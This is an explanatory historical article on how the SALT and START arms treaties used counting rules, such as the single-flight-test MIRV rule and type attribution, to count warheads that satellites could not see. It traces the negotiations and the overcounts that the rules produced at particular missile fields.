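# Counting rules in SALT and START: treating what can be seen as proof of what cannot

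## What is a counting rule, and why did the arms treaties need them?

A counting rule in an arms control treaty determines how a weapon counts toward a limit based on something the other side can observe, regardless of what is true of that particular weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote such rules into SALT II, the 1979 treaty from the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and into START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. The United States and Russia kept a few of them in New START, which they signed in 2010.

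The treaties needed counting rules because satellite photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried. A long-range missile sits in an underground silo with its warheads under a nose cone, so analysts can count the silos but cannot see whether the missile inside carries one warhead or ten. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, reviewed the capabilities of American monitoring and called its ability to tell a missile with several warheads from a similar missile with one "nonexistent." Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, an analysis for the US Congress, likewise concluded that once a missile is in its launcher, only physical inspection can give a sure count of its warheads.

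### The weapons and the means of watching them

Three kinds of weapon could carry a nuclear warhead from one superpower to the other. The first, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), is launched from land. SALT II (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics...*, 1979) sets its minimum range at 5,500 kilometres, roughly the shortest distance between the two countries' mainland borders. The second, the submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), is launched from a tube in a submarine. The third is the heavy bomber, and SALT II listed the current types as the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev.

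A missile's launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires it. The warhead travels in a reentry vehicle (RV), a cone-shaped container that shields it from heat and stress as it falls back through the atmosphere. Early missiles carried one RV each. In the late 1960s engineers learned to put several on one missile. The RVs sit on a dispenser called the bus, which manoeuvres after the booster has burned out and releases each RV toward its own target. RVs of this kind are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, and a missile that carries them is "MIRVed".

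Each side watched the other's weapons from outside, with satellites, radars and stations that intercepted radio signals. The treaties call these "national technical means" of verification (NTM). The phrase grew out of test-ban talks in 1961, when diplomats spoke of "existing means of detection", and according to Perry the Soviet side added the word "technical". As of 1977 neither government had officially discussed what the term covered. A 1974 Soviet journal article, quoted in Harris's *Breakout*, a draft report for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), explained it as mostly satellites. In the 1972 agreements each side promised not to interfere with the other's NTM and not to deliberately conceal things in ways that impede verification, although existing construction practices were exempt.

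The obvious alternative was to send inspectors. From 1946 until 1970 the United States officially held that arms agreements needed some form of on-site inspection. The Soviet Union usually replied that inspection before general and complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage, and in 1970 it ruled the idea out. By then Washington had already decided in private that it could accept agreements without inspectors. Perry doubted that the Americans would ever have accepted inspection, since Soviet officers could in return have gone from silo to silo looking under American nose cones. Lowenthal pointed out that a single visit proves little because the owner can add warheads the following week, so inspection would have to be comprehensive and repeated.

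### Why SALT I counted launchers

The first agreements, known together as SALT I, date from 26 May 1972. One of them, the Interim Agreement, capped offensive missiles by limiting launchers. Atomic Archive's history page, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, records that intensive research had gone into finding limits that each side could check without access to the other's territory. Launchers met that requirement because a silo takes a long time to dig and is hard to hide.

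Missiles themselves were hard to count. *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II*, an article by a critic of the talks, explains that cameras could not photograph through factory roofs, cloud often covered the main Soviet missile plants, and the Soviets moved finished missiles out at night in irregular batches. So launchers became what the article calls the "primary currency" of the negotiations. Another candidate was throw-weight, the total weight of warheads, dispenser and decoys that a missile can deliver. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense from 1973 to 1975, thought it was the most important measure. But estimating throw-weight requires tracking a test flight from launch to reentry and intercepting the data the missile transmits, and the Soviets encrypted some of those data.

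In a 1976 publication that Harris quotes, ACDA said that limits on the quality of weapons are generally harder to verify than limits on their quantity, and that the number of launchers is easier to monitor than the type of warhead on them. Harris inferred that negotiators are tempted to limit what they can verify, even where it matters less to the strategic balance than what they cannot verify.

As long as every missile carried one warhead, the number of launchers was close to the number of warheads a side could fire in one salvo, so the launcher was a good proxy (an observable feature that stands in for a hidden one). In 1968 the United States stopped building up its ICBM force, at 1,054, and began to test MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile. From then on it could double or triple the warheads on its missiles without building another silo.

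By 1972 launchers were such a poor proxy for warheads that counting them put the Soviet Union ahead, although the United States had more warheads. According to figures in Kieninger (2016), *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 2,347 launchers (1,607 ICBMs and 740 SLBMs) and the United States 1,710 (1,054 and 656), a Soviet lead of more than a third. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, deputy to national security adviser Henry Kissinger, defended the agreement in a letter to Ronald Reagan by counting warheads instead. He gave the United States about 5,900 and the Soviet Union 3,700, an American lead of nearly 60 percent. Haig had an obvious motive to prefer the warhead comparison, and sources differ on the exact ceilings. But the Department of Defense's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, confirms that the Americans had more warheads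 and that the Interim Agreement limited neither warheads nor MIRVs.

The American lead was temporary. The Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVed missiles in 1974 and for a time added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force. Edward Rowny, a general on the American delegation, recalled in his *Engineer Memoirs* that by the end of 1978 he thought the two sides were negotiating about the wrong things, because "launchers don't kill" but warheads do, and the Soviets were putting more warheads on each missile.

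MIRVs also changed what a surprise attack could achieve. With one warhead per missile, an attacker must use at least one missile to destroy each silo, and gains nothing in the exchange. A missile with several accurate warheads can threaten several silos, so whoever fires first may destroy more missiles than they use. Governments therefore most wanted to limit the number of warheads, which satellites could not count.

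Poor monitoring explains why SALT I counted launchers, but it explains less well why the agreement did not limit MIRVs. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), argues that the parties could have banned further flight tests of multiple reentry vehicles and monitored the ban without inspectors. An advisory committee under John J. McCloy told the Nixon administration the same thing at the time. In Krepon's view both governments wanted the weapon, and he gives little credence to Kissinger's 1974 remark that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world". The argument seems right about the late 1960s, because flight tests can be observed from outside the country and a missile that has never been tested with MIRVs is hard to rely on. A test ban could not solve the problem for the negotiators of SALT II, because by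 then both sides had MIRVed missiles in their silos, mixed in with single-warhead missiles that looked much the same from above. Any limit therefore needed a rule for counting them.

### What a counting rule is

Take one item *x*, say a missile in a silo. Let *H(x)* be the hidden fact that the parties care about, for instance how many warheads it carries. Let *O(x)* be something observable about the item or its type. A counting rule is an agreement that *x* counts as *f(O(x))*, where *f* is a function that the parties have fixed in advance. A party complies if

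Σ *f(O(x))* ≤ *L*,

where the sum runs over all its items and *L* is the treaty's ceiling. *H(x)* appears nowhere in the formula. The parties chose *O* because they believed it had something to do with *H*, but once they have signed, the count depends on *O* alone.

The treaties' characteristic phrase for this is "shall be considered", and a lawyer would call the resulting rules irrebuttable presumptions. One of the simplest is in Article III of the US Department of State's *START Treaty*, the text of START I, where each deployed launcher "shall be considered to contain" one missile. Here *O* is the launcher's existence and *H* is whether it contains a missile. SALT II used the same wording for launchers whose purpose might be in doubt. If a party has developed and tested a launcher for ICBMs, all launchers of that type "shall be considered" to be ICBM launchers. SALT II's best-known rule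 applied the same reasoning to MIRVs, so that one flight test could determine how a whole class of missiles counted.

Unlike a counting rule, ordinary intelligence evidence only makes a conclusion more or less likely, and the other side can contest it. A common example in the 1970s was the Soviet Backfire bomber. American officials worried that it could reach the United States, Soviet officials denied that this was its role, and calculations of its range could not settle the matter, because aerial refuelling makes the maximum range of any aircraft close to meaningless. Under a counting rule, the owner's claim that a particular missile carries only one warhead does not change how the missile is counted, even if the claim is true. The two governments could still dispute *O*, that is, whether a test released several RVs or whether two launchers belonged to the same type. They took such questions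 to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that Lowenthal describes as a place to raise and negotiate issues, with no power to rule on them.

A counting rule is also different from a ceiling. SALT II's ceiling was 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981, and the parties could have changed those numbers without changing the rules about what counted. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had a ceiling but no counting rule. It limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each and let each country decide what "deployed" meant. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that the United States counted bomber weapons stored near the bombers at their bases, while Russia left bomber weapons out because none were on the aircraft. The two countries could therefore report totals under the same limit that measured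 different things.

Finally, inspectors can check *H* itself. By looking at the front end of a missile, they learn how many RVs it carries that day, but they learn nothing directly about the missile in the next silo, so inspection regimes rely on random choice and repeated visits. A counting rule covers every silo at once without a visit, but it is wrong about some of them.

### Overcount and undercount

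A counting rule can overcount or undercount. Suppose a treaty assigns four warheads to every missile of some type, and a party owns 100 such missiles, which count as 400 warheads. If the party has loaded three on each, it has 300 warheads, and the rule overcounts by 100. If it has loaded five on each, it has 500, and the rule undercounts by 100. In the notation above, the error is Σ *f(O(x))* − Σ *H(x)*, which is positive for an overcount and negative for an undercount.

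An overcount hurts the owner, who uses up part of the treaty limit on weapons he doesn't have, while an undercount hurts his rival, who faces more weapons than the limit suggests. The owner knows the size of the error because he knows what he has loaded, but his rival has to guess.

START I's counting rules produced both overcounts and undercounts. After the United States retired its Peacekeeper ICBM in 2005, the missile's fifty empty silos still counted as armed, because the treaty treated every silo as holding a missile until the silo was destroyed by an agreed method. A State Department fact sheet, *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, lists this case among the "anomalies" of the START rules. The negotiators intentionally undercounted bomber weapons, counting an aircraft without long-range cruise missiles as a single warhead even if it could carry sixteen or more bombs and short-range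 missiles.

### The treaties in order

The unit of account moved over four decades from launchers toward warheads, though not every agreement took effect.

| Agreement | Date | What it counted | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (Interim Agreement) | May 1972 | Launchers of ICBMs and SLBMs | Yes, 1972–1977 |
| Vladivostok accord | November 1974 | Missiles and heavy bombers (2,400), of which 1,320 MIRVed | No; a framework for SALT II |
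| SALT II | June 1979 | Launchers and heavy bombers (2,400, then 2,250), with lower limits for MIRVed types | No |
| START I | July 1991 | Missiles and bombers (1,600), and the warheads attributed to them (6,000) | Yes, 1994–2009 |
| START II | January 1993 | Warheads attributed to missiles and bombers (3,000–3,500) | No |
| New START | April 2010 | Deployed missiles and bombers (700), RVs actually on missiles plus one warhead per bomber (1,550) | Yes, from 2011 until its term ended in February 2026 |

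President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Both governments still said they would observe it. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* dates the end of the American commitment to May 1986, when President Reagan cited Soviet violations.

The warhead ceilings in the table measure different things. For START I's limit of 6,000, the parties counted launchers of each type and multiplied by a number fixed for that type, a method the Arms Control Association calls type attribution. For missiles, New START's limit of 1,550 covers the reentry vehicles actually on board. The same force could therefore have a much lower total under New START than under START I, even if no warheads had been removed.

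## How did one flight test make every missile of a type count as MIRVed?

In November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed that each side could have 1,320 MIRVed missiles, but they did not agree on how to tell which missiles were MIRVed. Ford discussed this with his National Security Council on 29 January 1975, two days before the talks resumed in Geneva. Kissinger gave the president a briefing memorandum and the talking points for his own presentation (Kissinger 1975, *Meeting of the National Security Council*). The minutes record the discussion that followed (National Security Council 1975).

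The talking points drew on the work of the Verification Panel, a committee of officials from several agencies. The Panel had begun with a long list of ways the Soviets might hide MIRVs and a counting rule for each. It concluded that even the most elaborate rules could not guard against every problem that might arise by the mid-1980s. Kissinger therefore proposed that the delegation describe the problems to the Soviets, ask how they would solve them, and press for explicit rules on only a few points.

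### Why one test and not five

Under the most important of these rules, a missile would count as MIRVed if its booster was "of a type flight tested as a MIRVed missile", even if the owner had also developed a single-warhead version.

The Panel then had to decide how many MIRV tests a side could run before the type counted as MIRVed. A full development programme needed 15 to 20 flights, so a missile that had flown once with MIRVs was far from being a usable MIRVed weapon. Given those numbers, allowing about five tests seems harmless, and Kissinger told the meeting he had at first thought they could permit more than one.

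The problem was that a side could also use the other flights to develop MIRVs. Suppose a programme needs 20 flights, and the bus releases one warhead on 15 of them and several on the other five. If only those five count as MIRV tests, the side has stayed within its allowance. But it has flown its bus 20 times and developed a complete MIRV system on a missile that still counts as having one warhead.

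The Panel could have closed this gap by counting every flight of a MIRV bus as a MIRV test, whatever the bus released. But the two governments would then have had to agree on what a MIRV bus was, which is awkward because some single-warhead missiles use a similar device to aim their one warhead. Kissinger said that the Panel chose the single-test criterion to avoid such problems of definition. Under that criterion, a side could fly its bus with one warhead any number of times, but the first flight with two would make every missile of that type count as MIRVed.

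A country could still try to cheat by developing the system entirely with single-warhead flights. In his conference paper *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, Potter (1977) doubted that this was a real difficulty. He thought that observers could probably detect a bus releasing even one warhead, and that a flight without the bus working would not test the whole missile. But even if observers saw the bus release one warhead, the flight would not meet a definition that required a test with multiple warheads.

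Ford asked whether a failed test would count. According to the National Security Council minutes, Kissinger replied that "a single MIRV test would count" and made no exception for failures. He added that if the Soviets made a fuss, he might come back to the president and go up to five tests. So the one-test threshold was partly a bargaining position. Potter notes that Kissinger had told journalists two months earlier that the principle of counting MIRVs by type was "non-negotiable". He seems to have meant it, because he still wanted every missile of a tested type to count even if the threshold rose.

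He also argued that the rule would not disadvantage an honest party, because nobody who plans a single-warhead missile has a reason to test it with MIRVs. That is true of a missile with only one version, but the Soviets were developing the SS-18, the largest of their new ICBMs, both with one large warhead and with MIRVs. Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, told the meeting that the SS-18s in silos so far appeared to be the single-warhead version. The rule would have counted them as MIRVed anyway, because the Americans saw no way to tell the two versions apart once the missiles were in their silos.

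### Highly desirable, less urgent, and more trouble than they were worth

The Panel sorted its rules into three classes and put the single-test criterion in the "highly desirable" class, along with a rule for silos. American analysts believed that all the new Soviet MIRVed ICBMs needed changes to existing silos, and that they could identify these changes. Any silo the Soviets altered in this way would therefore count as MIRVed, whatever they put in it.

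Submarines needed a different rule because the Panel expected the Soviets to develop a MIRVed missile that fitted the existing tubes of their Delta-class boats. Once one boat carried such missiles, every tube in the class would count as MIRVed. The class had 420 tubes, far more than the Soviets could have filled with MIRVed missiles in a year, so the Panel was willing to add them to the count at 200 a year. A ban on interfering with NTM also belonged to this class of rules, although Kissinger preferred not to raise the encryption of missile test data in Geneva.

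Under the last of the highly desirable rules, a launcher that had once counted as MIRVed would always count as MIRVed unless its owner dismantled it, destroyed it, or converted it by a procedure both sides had agreed on. The Panel imagined the Soviets wanting to replace some MIRVed ICBMs with MIRVed submarine missiles late in the agreement while staying under the limit of 1,320. They could then announce that certain silos now held single-warhead missiles, and the Americans could not check. Kissinger saw no way to permit such a change unless the silo was dismantled or destroyed. Schlesinger pointed out that the United States might one day want to make the same trade and keep its silos, so he asked that the rule stress agreed procedures and not mention destruction.

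Rules in the middle category were "desirable but lower priority". One would have counted a silo as MIRVed if its owner changed its length or diameter. The Soviets might deepen the silos of the SS-11, an older missile without MIRVs, only to protect them against attack, but a few extra feet could also make room for the new SS-17. Kissinger thought the United States could accept some hardening, "but if they start digging, we'd have to count it." Another rule would have counted every launcher in a missile complex as MIRVed if any launcher there was. This was a problem for the Americans, who planned to mix two kinds of Minuteman at Malmstrom in Montana.

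The third class held rules that would probably cause more problems than they were worth, and the most instructive of these concerned silo size. The Panel worried that the Soviets might develop a new MIRVed missile that fitted an unmodified SS-11 silo. A rule counting every silo large enough to hold a MIRVed missile would have covered that case. It would have been stricter than the rule about altered silos and hard to evade, since nobody can hide a silo's diameter for long. But the MIRVed Minuteman III fitted the same silos as the single-warhead Minuteman II, and the silos looked the same from outside, so the rule would have overcounted American missiles. Kissinger joked that it would be fine if the American negotiator could get it applied to one side only. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman silos and planned to put MIRVed missiles in 550 of them. Counting all 1,000 would have meant an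 overcount of 450, about a third of the 1,320 allowed.

The Panel seems to have ranked the rules less by how well they would expose MIRVs than by which side's missiles they would overcount. Counting altered silos would do the Americans little harm because they could deploy Minuteman III without visibly altering anything. Counting silos by size was a better safeguard, but the Americans dropped it because it applied to them. Kissinger expected the Soviets to see this and warned that they would turn every American rule against the United States. He also thought the high ceiling would help, since a side with little reason to cheat gives up little by accepting a strict rule.

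### How the Soviets accepted the rule

The Soviet delegation was still resisting this rule late in 1975. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* includes a draft treaty of 13 November 1975 with the two sides' competing wordings in brackets. The Americans proposed counting a missile as MIRVed if its booster was of a type "flight-tested one or more times with a MIRV system." The Soviet delegation rejected this on instructions from its government, and also rejected an American protocol on MIRV verification. Its own wording defined MIRVed launchers as those containing missiles equipped with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles.

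The Soviets wanted to count the hidden fact *H*, while the Americans wanted to count the observable *O*. In principle, the Soviet definition would have produced no overcount. But only the owner knew what a silo contained, so the Americans would have had to trust Moscow's total.

The Soviet Union accepted the counting rule in two stages, which ACDA director Fred Iklé described to Kissinger in *SALT MIRV Verification* in the autumn of 1976. Iklé recalled that the Soviet leadership had already told Kissinger it was willing to treat any missile tested with MIRVs as MIRVed. This settled the status of the missiles, but not which of the silos visible to satellites to count. At the end of September 1976 the Soviet delegation in Geneva said that it would count all launchers of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 under the 1,320 limit, except at two missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, which it wanted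 to treat as a special case.

Iklé called this a major step, and it included the SS-18, over which Kissinger had expected the most trouble. It is less clear why the Soviets moved when they did. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, an adviser to Kissinger, had expected them to delay because they linked the question to limits on cruise missiles. The height of the ceiling may have mattered more. At the January 1975 meeting, Kissinger had said the Soviets might have found the ceiling high enough to accept.

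SALT II's definition of independent targeting closely follows the Soviet draft, which described the equipment used for it: a dispensing mechanism, computers, and jet engines or aerodynamic systems. The American draft had instead defined it by whether a missile could control the distance between its warheads' aim points, both along the flight path and across it. The treaty's definition also has a clause for any other devices that might be developed in the future.

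### From a tested missile to a counted launcher

The finished rule is in Article II(5) of SALT II, but the article itself is one sentence long, and most of the working parts are in notes that the parties signed with the treaty. FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), published by the Federation of American Scientists, prints these notes under each article. Taken in order, they lead from a single flight to a national total:

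1. A party flight-tests a missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles.
2. All missiles of that type are then MIRVed, even if the party has also flown some of them with only one RV.
3. Any launcher that contains or launches a MIRVed missile is considered to have been developed and tested for launching MIRVed missiles.
4. All launchers of the same type as that launcher are considered to have been developed and tested for the same purpose.
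5. All launchers of that type, except those used only for testing or training, count toward the limits on MIRVed systems in Article V.

MIRVed status thus extends from one missile to all missiles of its type, and from one launcher to all launchers of its type. A launcher counts as MIRVed if any launcher of its type has contained or launched a missile of a type that has been tested even once with two or more independently targetable RVs. This holds whatever missile the launcher now contains and however many warheads that missile carries. A silo holding a single-warhead SS-18 counted as MIRVed because another SS-18, fired from a test range years before, had released several RVs.

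Extending the rule to every launcher of a type made it usable from space. The Americans needed to recognise only the type of silo, rather than show, silo by silo, that a MIRVed missile had gone in. The parties also agreed that if either built or converted launchers after the treaty entered into force, those for MIRVed missiles had to differ from the others in features visible from outside.

The treaty settles some borderline cases by listing the missiles that were MIRVed on the day of signature: Minuteman III, Poseidon and the Trident C-4 for the United States, and the RS-16, RS-18 and RS-20 (which Americans called the SS-17, SS-19 and SS-18) and the submarine-launched RSM-50 for the Soviet Union. The parties agreed to notify each other of later additions through the Standing Consultative Commission. The definition does not require a test to succeed, which agrees with Kissinger's answer to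 Ford. But Potter, writing two years before the treaty, had described the American rule as applying to missiles tested "successfully".

Article V then sets three limits, one inside another. Let *I* be the number of launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, *S* the number for MIRVed SLBMs, *A* the number of MIRVed ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, and *B* the number of heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. Then

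*I* ≤ 820,

*I* + *S* + *A* ≤ 1,200,

*I* + *S* + *A* + *B* ≤ 1,320.

A party that built the full 820 ICBM launchers could also have 380 MIRVed submarine tubes and 120 cruise-missile bombers. It could give up missiles to have more of these bombers, but it could not make the reverse trade. The limit of 1,320 agreed at Vladivostok had covered only MIRVed missiles, while SALT II counted cruise-missile bombers under it too.

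The parties also needed to know when a launcher entered the count and when it left. Under Article VI, a silo being converted for MIRVed missiles counts from the stage of the work that "first definitely indicates" the conversion. A submarine's launchers count from its first trip to sea after conversion. A launcher leaves the count only when its owner dismantles it, destroys it, or removes it by procedures agreed in the Standing Consultative Commission, which were to include procedures for converting a MIRVed launcher into an ordinary one. This is the Panel's 1975 rule, "once MIRVed, always MIRVed", with the emphasis Schlesinger had asked for.

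### How Article IV protected the rule

A rule that counts missiles by type has two weak points. A party might put more warheads on a type than anyone had seen it carry, or change a missile so much that the old test results were little use in judging it. Several provisions of Article IV deal with these possibilities.

For each MIRVed type, the parties listed the maximum number of RVs it had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979, from four on the RS-16 to fourteen on Poseidon. Neither party could afterwards test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more. This rule also covered ICBMs that had flown with only one RV, so after 1979 a party could not lawfully turn one of these into a MIRVed missile by testing it with two. The single-test criterion therefore mattered little for ICBMs, except for classifying the types already on the list and the one new type that the treaty allowed each side.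 It mattered more for submarine missiles, where a new type could carry up to fourteen RVs.

The parties also foresaw that a side could use a flight test to practise releasing more RVs than the bus carried. The bus might release ten, turn toward an eleventh aim point and perform the release manoeuvre without releasing anything. Observers would count ten objects, but the engineers would have learned how to deliver eleven RVs. An agreed statement therefore limits the number of "procedures for releasing or for dispensing" in a flight to the maximum number of RVs for the type. These procedures are the manoeuvres that a missile makes to aim and release its RVs, and they count "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released or dispensed." Releases of decoys to confuse defences do not count as long as the missile makes them by a different procedure.

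This clause addressed a problem that the Panel had wanted to avoid in 1975, when it set aside any definition based on what the bus did rather than what it released, because that seemed too complicated. The 1979 wording allowed an existing type of ICBM that had flown only with a single RV one release procedure per flight. A test in which its bus rehearsed several releases with one warhead on board would have violated the treaty.

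Weight limits made such a scheme harder still. A party could not fit a MIRVed ICBM of an existing type with RVs lighter than the lightest it had already flown on that type, so it could not shrink its warheads to make room for more. If an existing type carried one RV and a device for aiming it, the RV had to weigh at least half of the missile's throw-weight. Two RVs of that weight would use up the entire throw-weight, leaving none for the aiming device.

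The treaty allowed each party to test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM during its term. An ICBM counted as new if it differed from those flown by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or in the propellant of any stage (liquid or solid), or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent. If an existing missile had a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, a replacement with 1,050 would still be the old type by this measure, and one with 1,060 would be new.

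Under a literal reading of the 5 percent test, removing some RVs from a missile might have made it a new type, because it would weigh less. The parties therefore agreed to disregard a drop in weight that came only from carrying fewer RVs, fewer decoys, or correspondingly less propellant. A missile with a lighter load remained the same type and still counted as MIRVed.

The one permitted new missile raised the opposite problem, because a design changes during development. Its stages and propellants had to match those of the first missile launched. Its size and weight were fixed at the twenty-fifth launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, and later missiles had to stay within 5 percent of those values. During the last twelve of these launches, no measurement could vary by more than 10 percent from flight to flight. This prevented a party from testing several designs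 and choosing among them afterwards.

### The objection that nobody could verify a MIRV limit

Many specialists had said that no limit on deployed MIRVs could be verified. Herbert Scoville, a former head of science and intelligence at the CIA, made this argument to a Senate subcommittee in 1970, and Potter quotes him. An owner can replace one large warhead with several smaller ones without changing the outside of the missile. Scoville said that even inspection would be difficult. Inspectors would need access to any deployed missile at such short notice that the owner could not switch the warheads first, and they would have to look inside the nose cone or examine it at close range with something like X-rays. He doubted that either government would agree to this. He concluded that the two sides should stop MIRVs before testing was complete. Once both had tested them, people who thought it was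 too late for a limit used the same argument.

Potter replied that this treats verification as a shell game, in which the inspector has to find which missiles have MIRVs under the nose cone. American negotiators had moved to what he called an "all or nothing" approach, which counts every missile of a tested type as MIRVed. This answers Scoville's argument as he stated it, because the type rule does not require the United States to know what a given missile carries, which Scoville had shown it could not learn.

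The rule works less well when the types are hard to tell apart. Potter took this criticism from a 1976 article on verifying SALT by Jan Lodal, the National Security Council official who had written the minutes of the January 1975 meeting. Lodal pointed out that the rule cannot distinguish between two identical launchers when only one contains MIRVs. If the Soviets developed a MIRVed missile that fitted their older submarines, the Americans would not know how many boats carried it. One alternative was to count every launcher that could fire a MIRVed missile, but Lodal rejected it for the reason the Panel had given, the Minuteman II silos.

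Potter thought secret deployment was less of a danger than Lodal suggested, because the Soviets would be reluctant to rely on a missile they had not fully tested in its operational launcher. He expected the real difficulty to be political and economic, because the count might suddenly rise by hundreds when a new missile fitted an old launcher. The governments would then have to abandon the limit, raise it, or dismantle other MIRVed weapons to make room. The Panel seems to have seen the same difficulty, since it offered to count Delta-class tubes at 200 a year.

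He was also uneasy about how much the rule depended on the high ceiling. Lodal estimated that the Soviets could not have deployed 1,320 MIRVed missiles before about 1981 even with a crash programme, so for several years they had little to gain by hiding any. Duckett had told Ford the same in 1975 and added that the problem would change if the two sides moved on to reductions. A lower ceiling makes each hidden missile more valuable to the side hiding it. Potter did not think this ruled out a strict limit based on counting rules, but he preferred to restrict flight tests.

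Potter proposed banning test flights of land-based MIRVed missiles that were already in service. The services fire a few missiles every year to find faults and the effects of ageing. The US Air Force told the Senate that it had averaged 43 launches a year since 1961, and that with only five to ten it would "definitely have to reduce" its confidence in the missiles' reliability and accuracy. Potter expected a complete ban to make commanders distrust their MIRVed ICBMs and replace them with single-warhead missiles, which they could still test. Like the counting rule, the ban would have relied on observing flights, which is much easier than finding MIRVs in silos. But observers could have trouble telling a MIRV test from a test of simpler multiple warheads if the RVs landed close together, so he preferred to ban both kinds of test.

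## What happened to weapons that only looked like the counted kind?

SALT II counted launchers and aircraft by type, so the count could include some that lacked the capability the parties wanted to limit. A silo built for a MIRVed missile might hold an older missile without MIRVs, and a tanker might have the same airframe as a bomber. The two governments counted some of these look-alikes anyway, excluded others if the owner made them visibly different, and exempted a few by declaration.

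### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The Soviet Union had 180 ICBM launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Ukraine, all of the type that American analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19. But Iklé told Kissinger in 1976 that some of them contained SS-19s and others SS-11s, and that American intelligence had "no hard evidence on the mix." The Soviet delegation wanted to treat these two fields as a special case when it agreed to count all other SS-19 launchers.

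The Americans had asked about both fields by name in the previous session of the talks. The Soviets now replied that more of the launchers held missiles without MIRVs than with them. Iklé took some comfort from this exchange, because it was the first sign that the Soviets had put SS-11s in SS-19 launchers only at these two places.

According to the Soviet reply, more than half of the 180 launchers held SS-11s, which were not MIRVed, so counting all 180 as launchers of MIRVed missiles overcounted by at least 91. American analysts had counted 120 SS-11 launchers at the two fields in October 1972. If all 120 of those missiles were still there in 1976, the other 60 launchers held SS-19s and the overcount was 120. This fits the Soviet reply, although the mix could have changed in four years. An overcount of 91 would be 11 percent of the 820 launchers allowed for MIRVed ICBMs, and 120 would be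 nearly 15 percent.

The lower bound depends on the accuracy of the Soviet statement. The delegation had a reason to exaggerate, since a larger number of SS-11s made a stronger case for special treatment, and the Americans could not look inside the silos to check.

In the end the Soviets gave up the special case. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* records that the parties agreed, in a note to Article II called the Fourth Common Understanding, to count all ICBM launchers in the two areas toward the limits on MIRVed systems. The type rule already covered any launcher of the same type as one that held an SS-19, but a party could still argue about whether two launchers were of the same type. Naming the areas made that argument irrelevant, because any ICBM launcher there counted, whatever it looked like and whatever was in it.

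The overcount probably did little to constrain the Soviets at first. When they signed the treaty in June 1979, they declared 608 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, a figure that should include the 180. That left room for another 212 under the limit of 820, and the overcount would have constrained them only as they approached that limit. They could also have eliminated the overcount by replacing the SS-11s with SS-19s, which would not have added to their total. A rule that counts look-alikes therefore gives the owner some reason to convert them into the weapons they resemble.

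### Malmstrom and counting by complex

The Americans had worried about a similar overcount on their own side, from the Verification Panel's rule that one MIRVed launcher would make a whole missile complex count. According to Kissinger's talking points for the meeting with Ford, the Soviets might secretly put MIRVed missiles in ordinary silos, and this was most worrying at complexes with a mixture of both. Duckett added that analysts could often recognise a MIRV deployment by its support base. A support base shows that there are MIRVs somewhere in the field but not which silos they are in, so the complex was a natural unit to count.

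Malmstrom had 200 Minuteman silos, and the Air Force planned to put Minuteman IIIs in 50 of them to complete its force of 550. According to the National Security Council minutes, Kissinger told Ford that counting by complex would make all 200 silos count, and that "we would be giving up 150 MIRVs." By the estimate in his talking points, the United States would pass the limit of 1,320 by 1981, as new missile submarines entered service, and would then have to stop the submarine programme or dismantle silos.

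Ford's advisers went through several ways around the problem:

- They could treat the squadron with the 50 MIRVed missiles as a complex of its own, since it was geographically separate. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested moving the MIRV support building out to it. Schlesinger thought this would not help, because there was already a support facility at the main base and a suspicious observer would still count 200.
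- They could use a field with only 150 silos, which would cut the overcount from 150 to 100. Kissinger said this would leave room for two more Trident submarines. Brown put the cost at half a billion dollars, because the Air Force had already prepared silos and guidance systems at Malmstrom.
- They could invite Soviet inspectors to look at the other 150 silos. Kissinger and Alexis Johnson, who led the delegation in Geneva, were sure that the Soviets would refuse. Brown was also concerned about what inspectors might learn from the electronics.
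- They could wait until they knew what the Soviets wanted. The estimates of what this would cost ranged from about $150,000 for the first month, which Brown gave, to $3 million for four or five months, which Kissinger had from the Department of Defense.

Schlesinger wanted to go ahead because crews had already removed three of the old missiles and two of the new ones were at the site. His deputy, William Clements, said they could remove the new missiles later. Ford reminded him that under one of the Panel's rules, a launcher that had once held a MIRVed missile would continue to count. Clements had apparently not noticed that the rule applied to Malmstrom. Ford preferred to pause the work for at least six weeks.

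The rule Ford had in mind became Article VI(6) of SALT II, which covers bombers as well as missile launchers. Its drawback is that a party that has actually removed the MIRVed missiles from its silos gets no credit for this until it has also done the agreed work on them.

SALT II's clause on Derazhnya and Pervomaysk has the same effect as counting by complex at those two fields, but the treaty did not adopt that method as a general rule. Article II has no such clause for Malmstrom. At signature the United States declared 550 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, the number it had planned, so its look-alike Minuteman II silos stayed out of the count. The Soviets overcounted their ICBMs by at least 91, if their own statement was true, while the Americans had no overcount.

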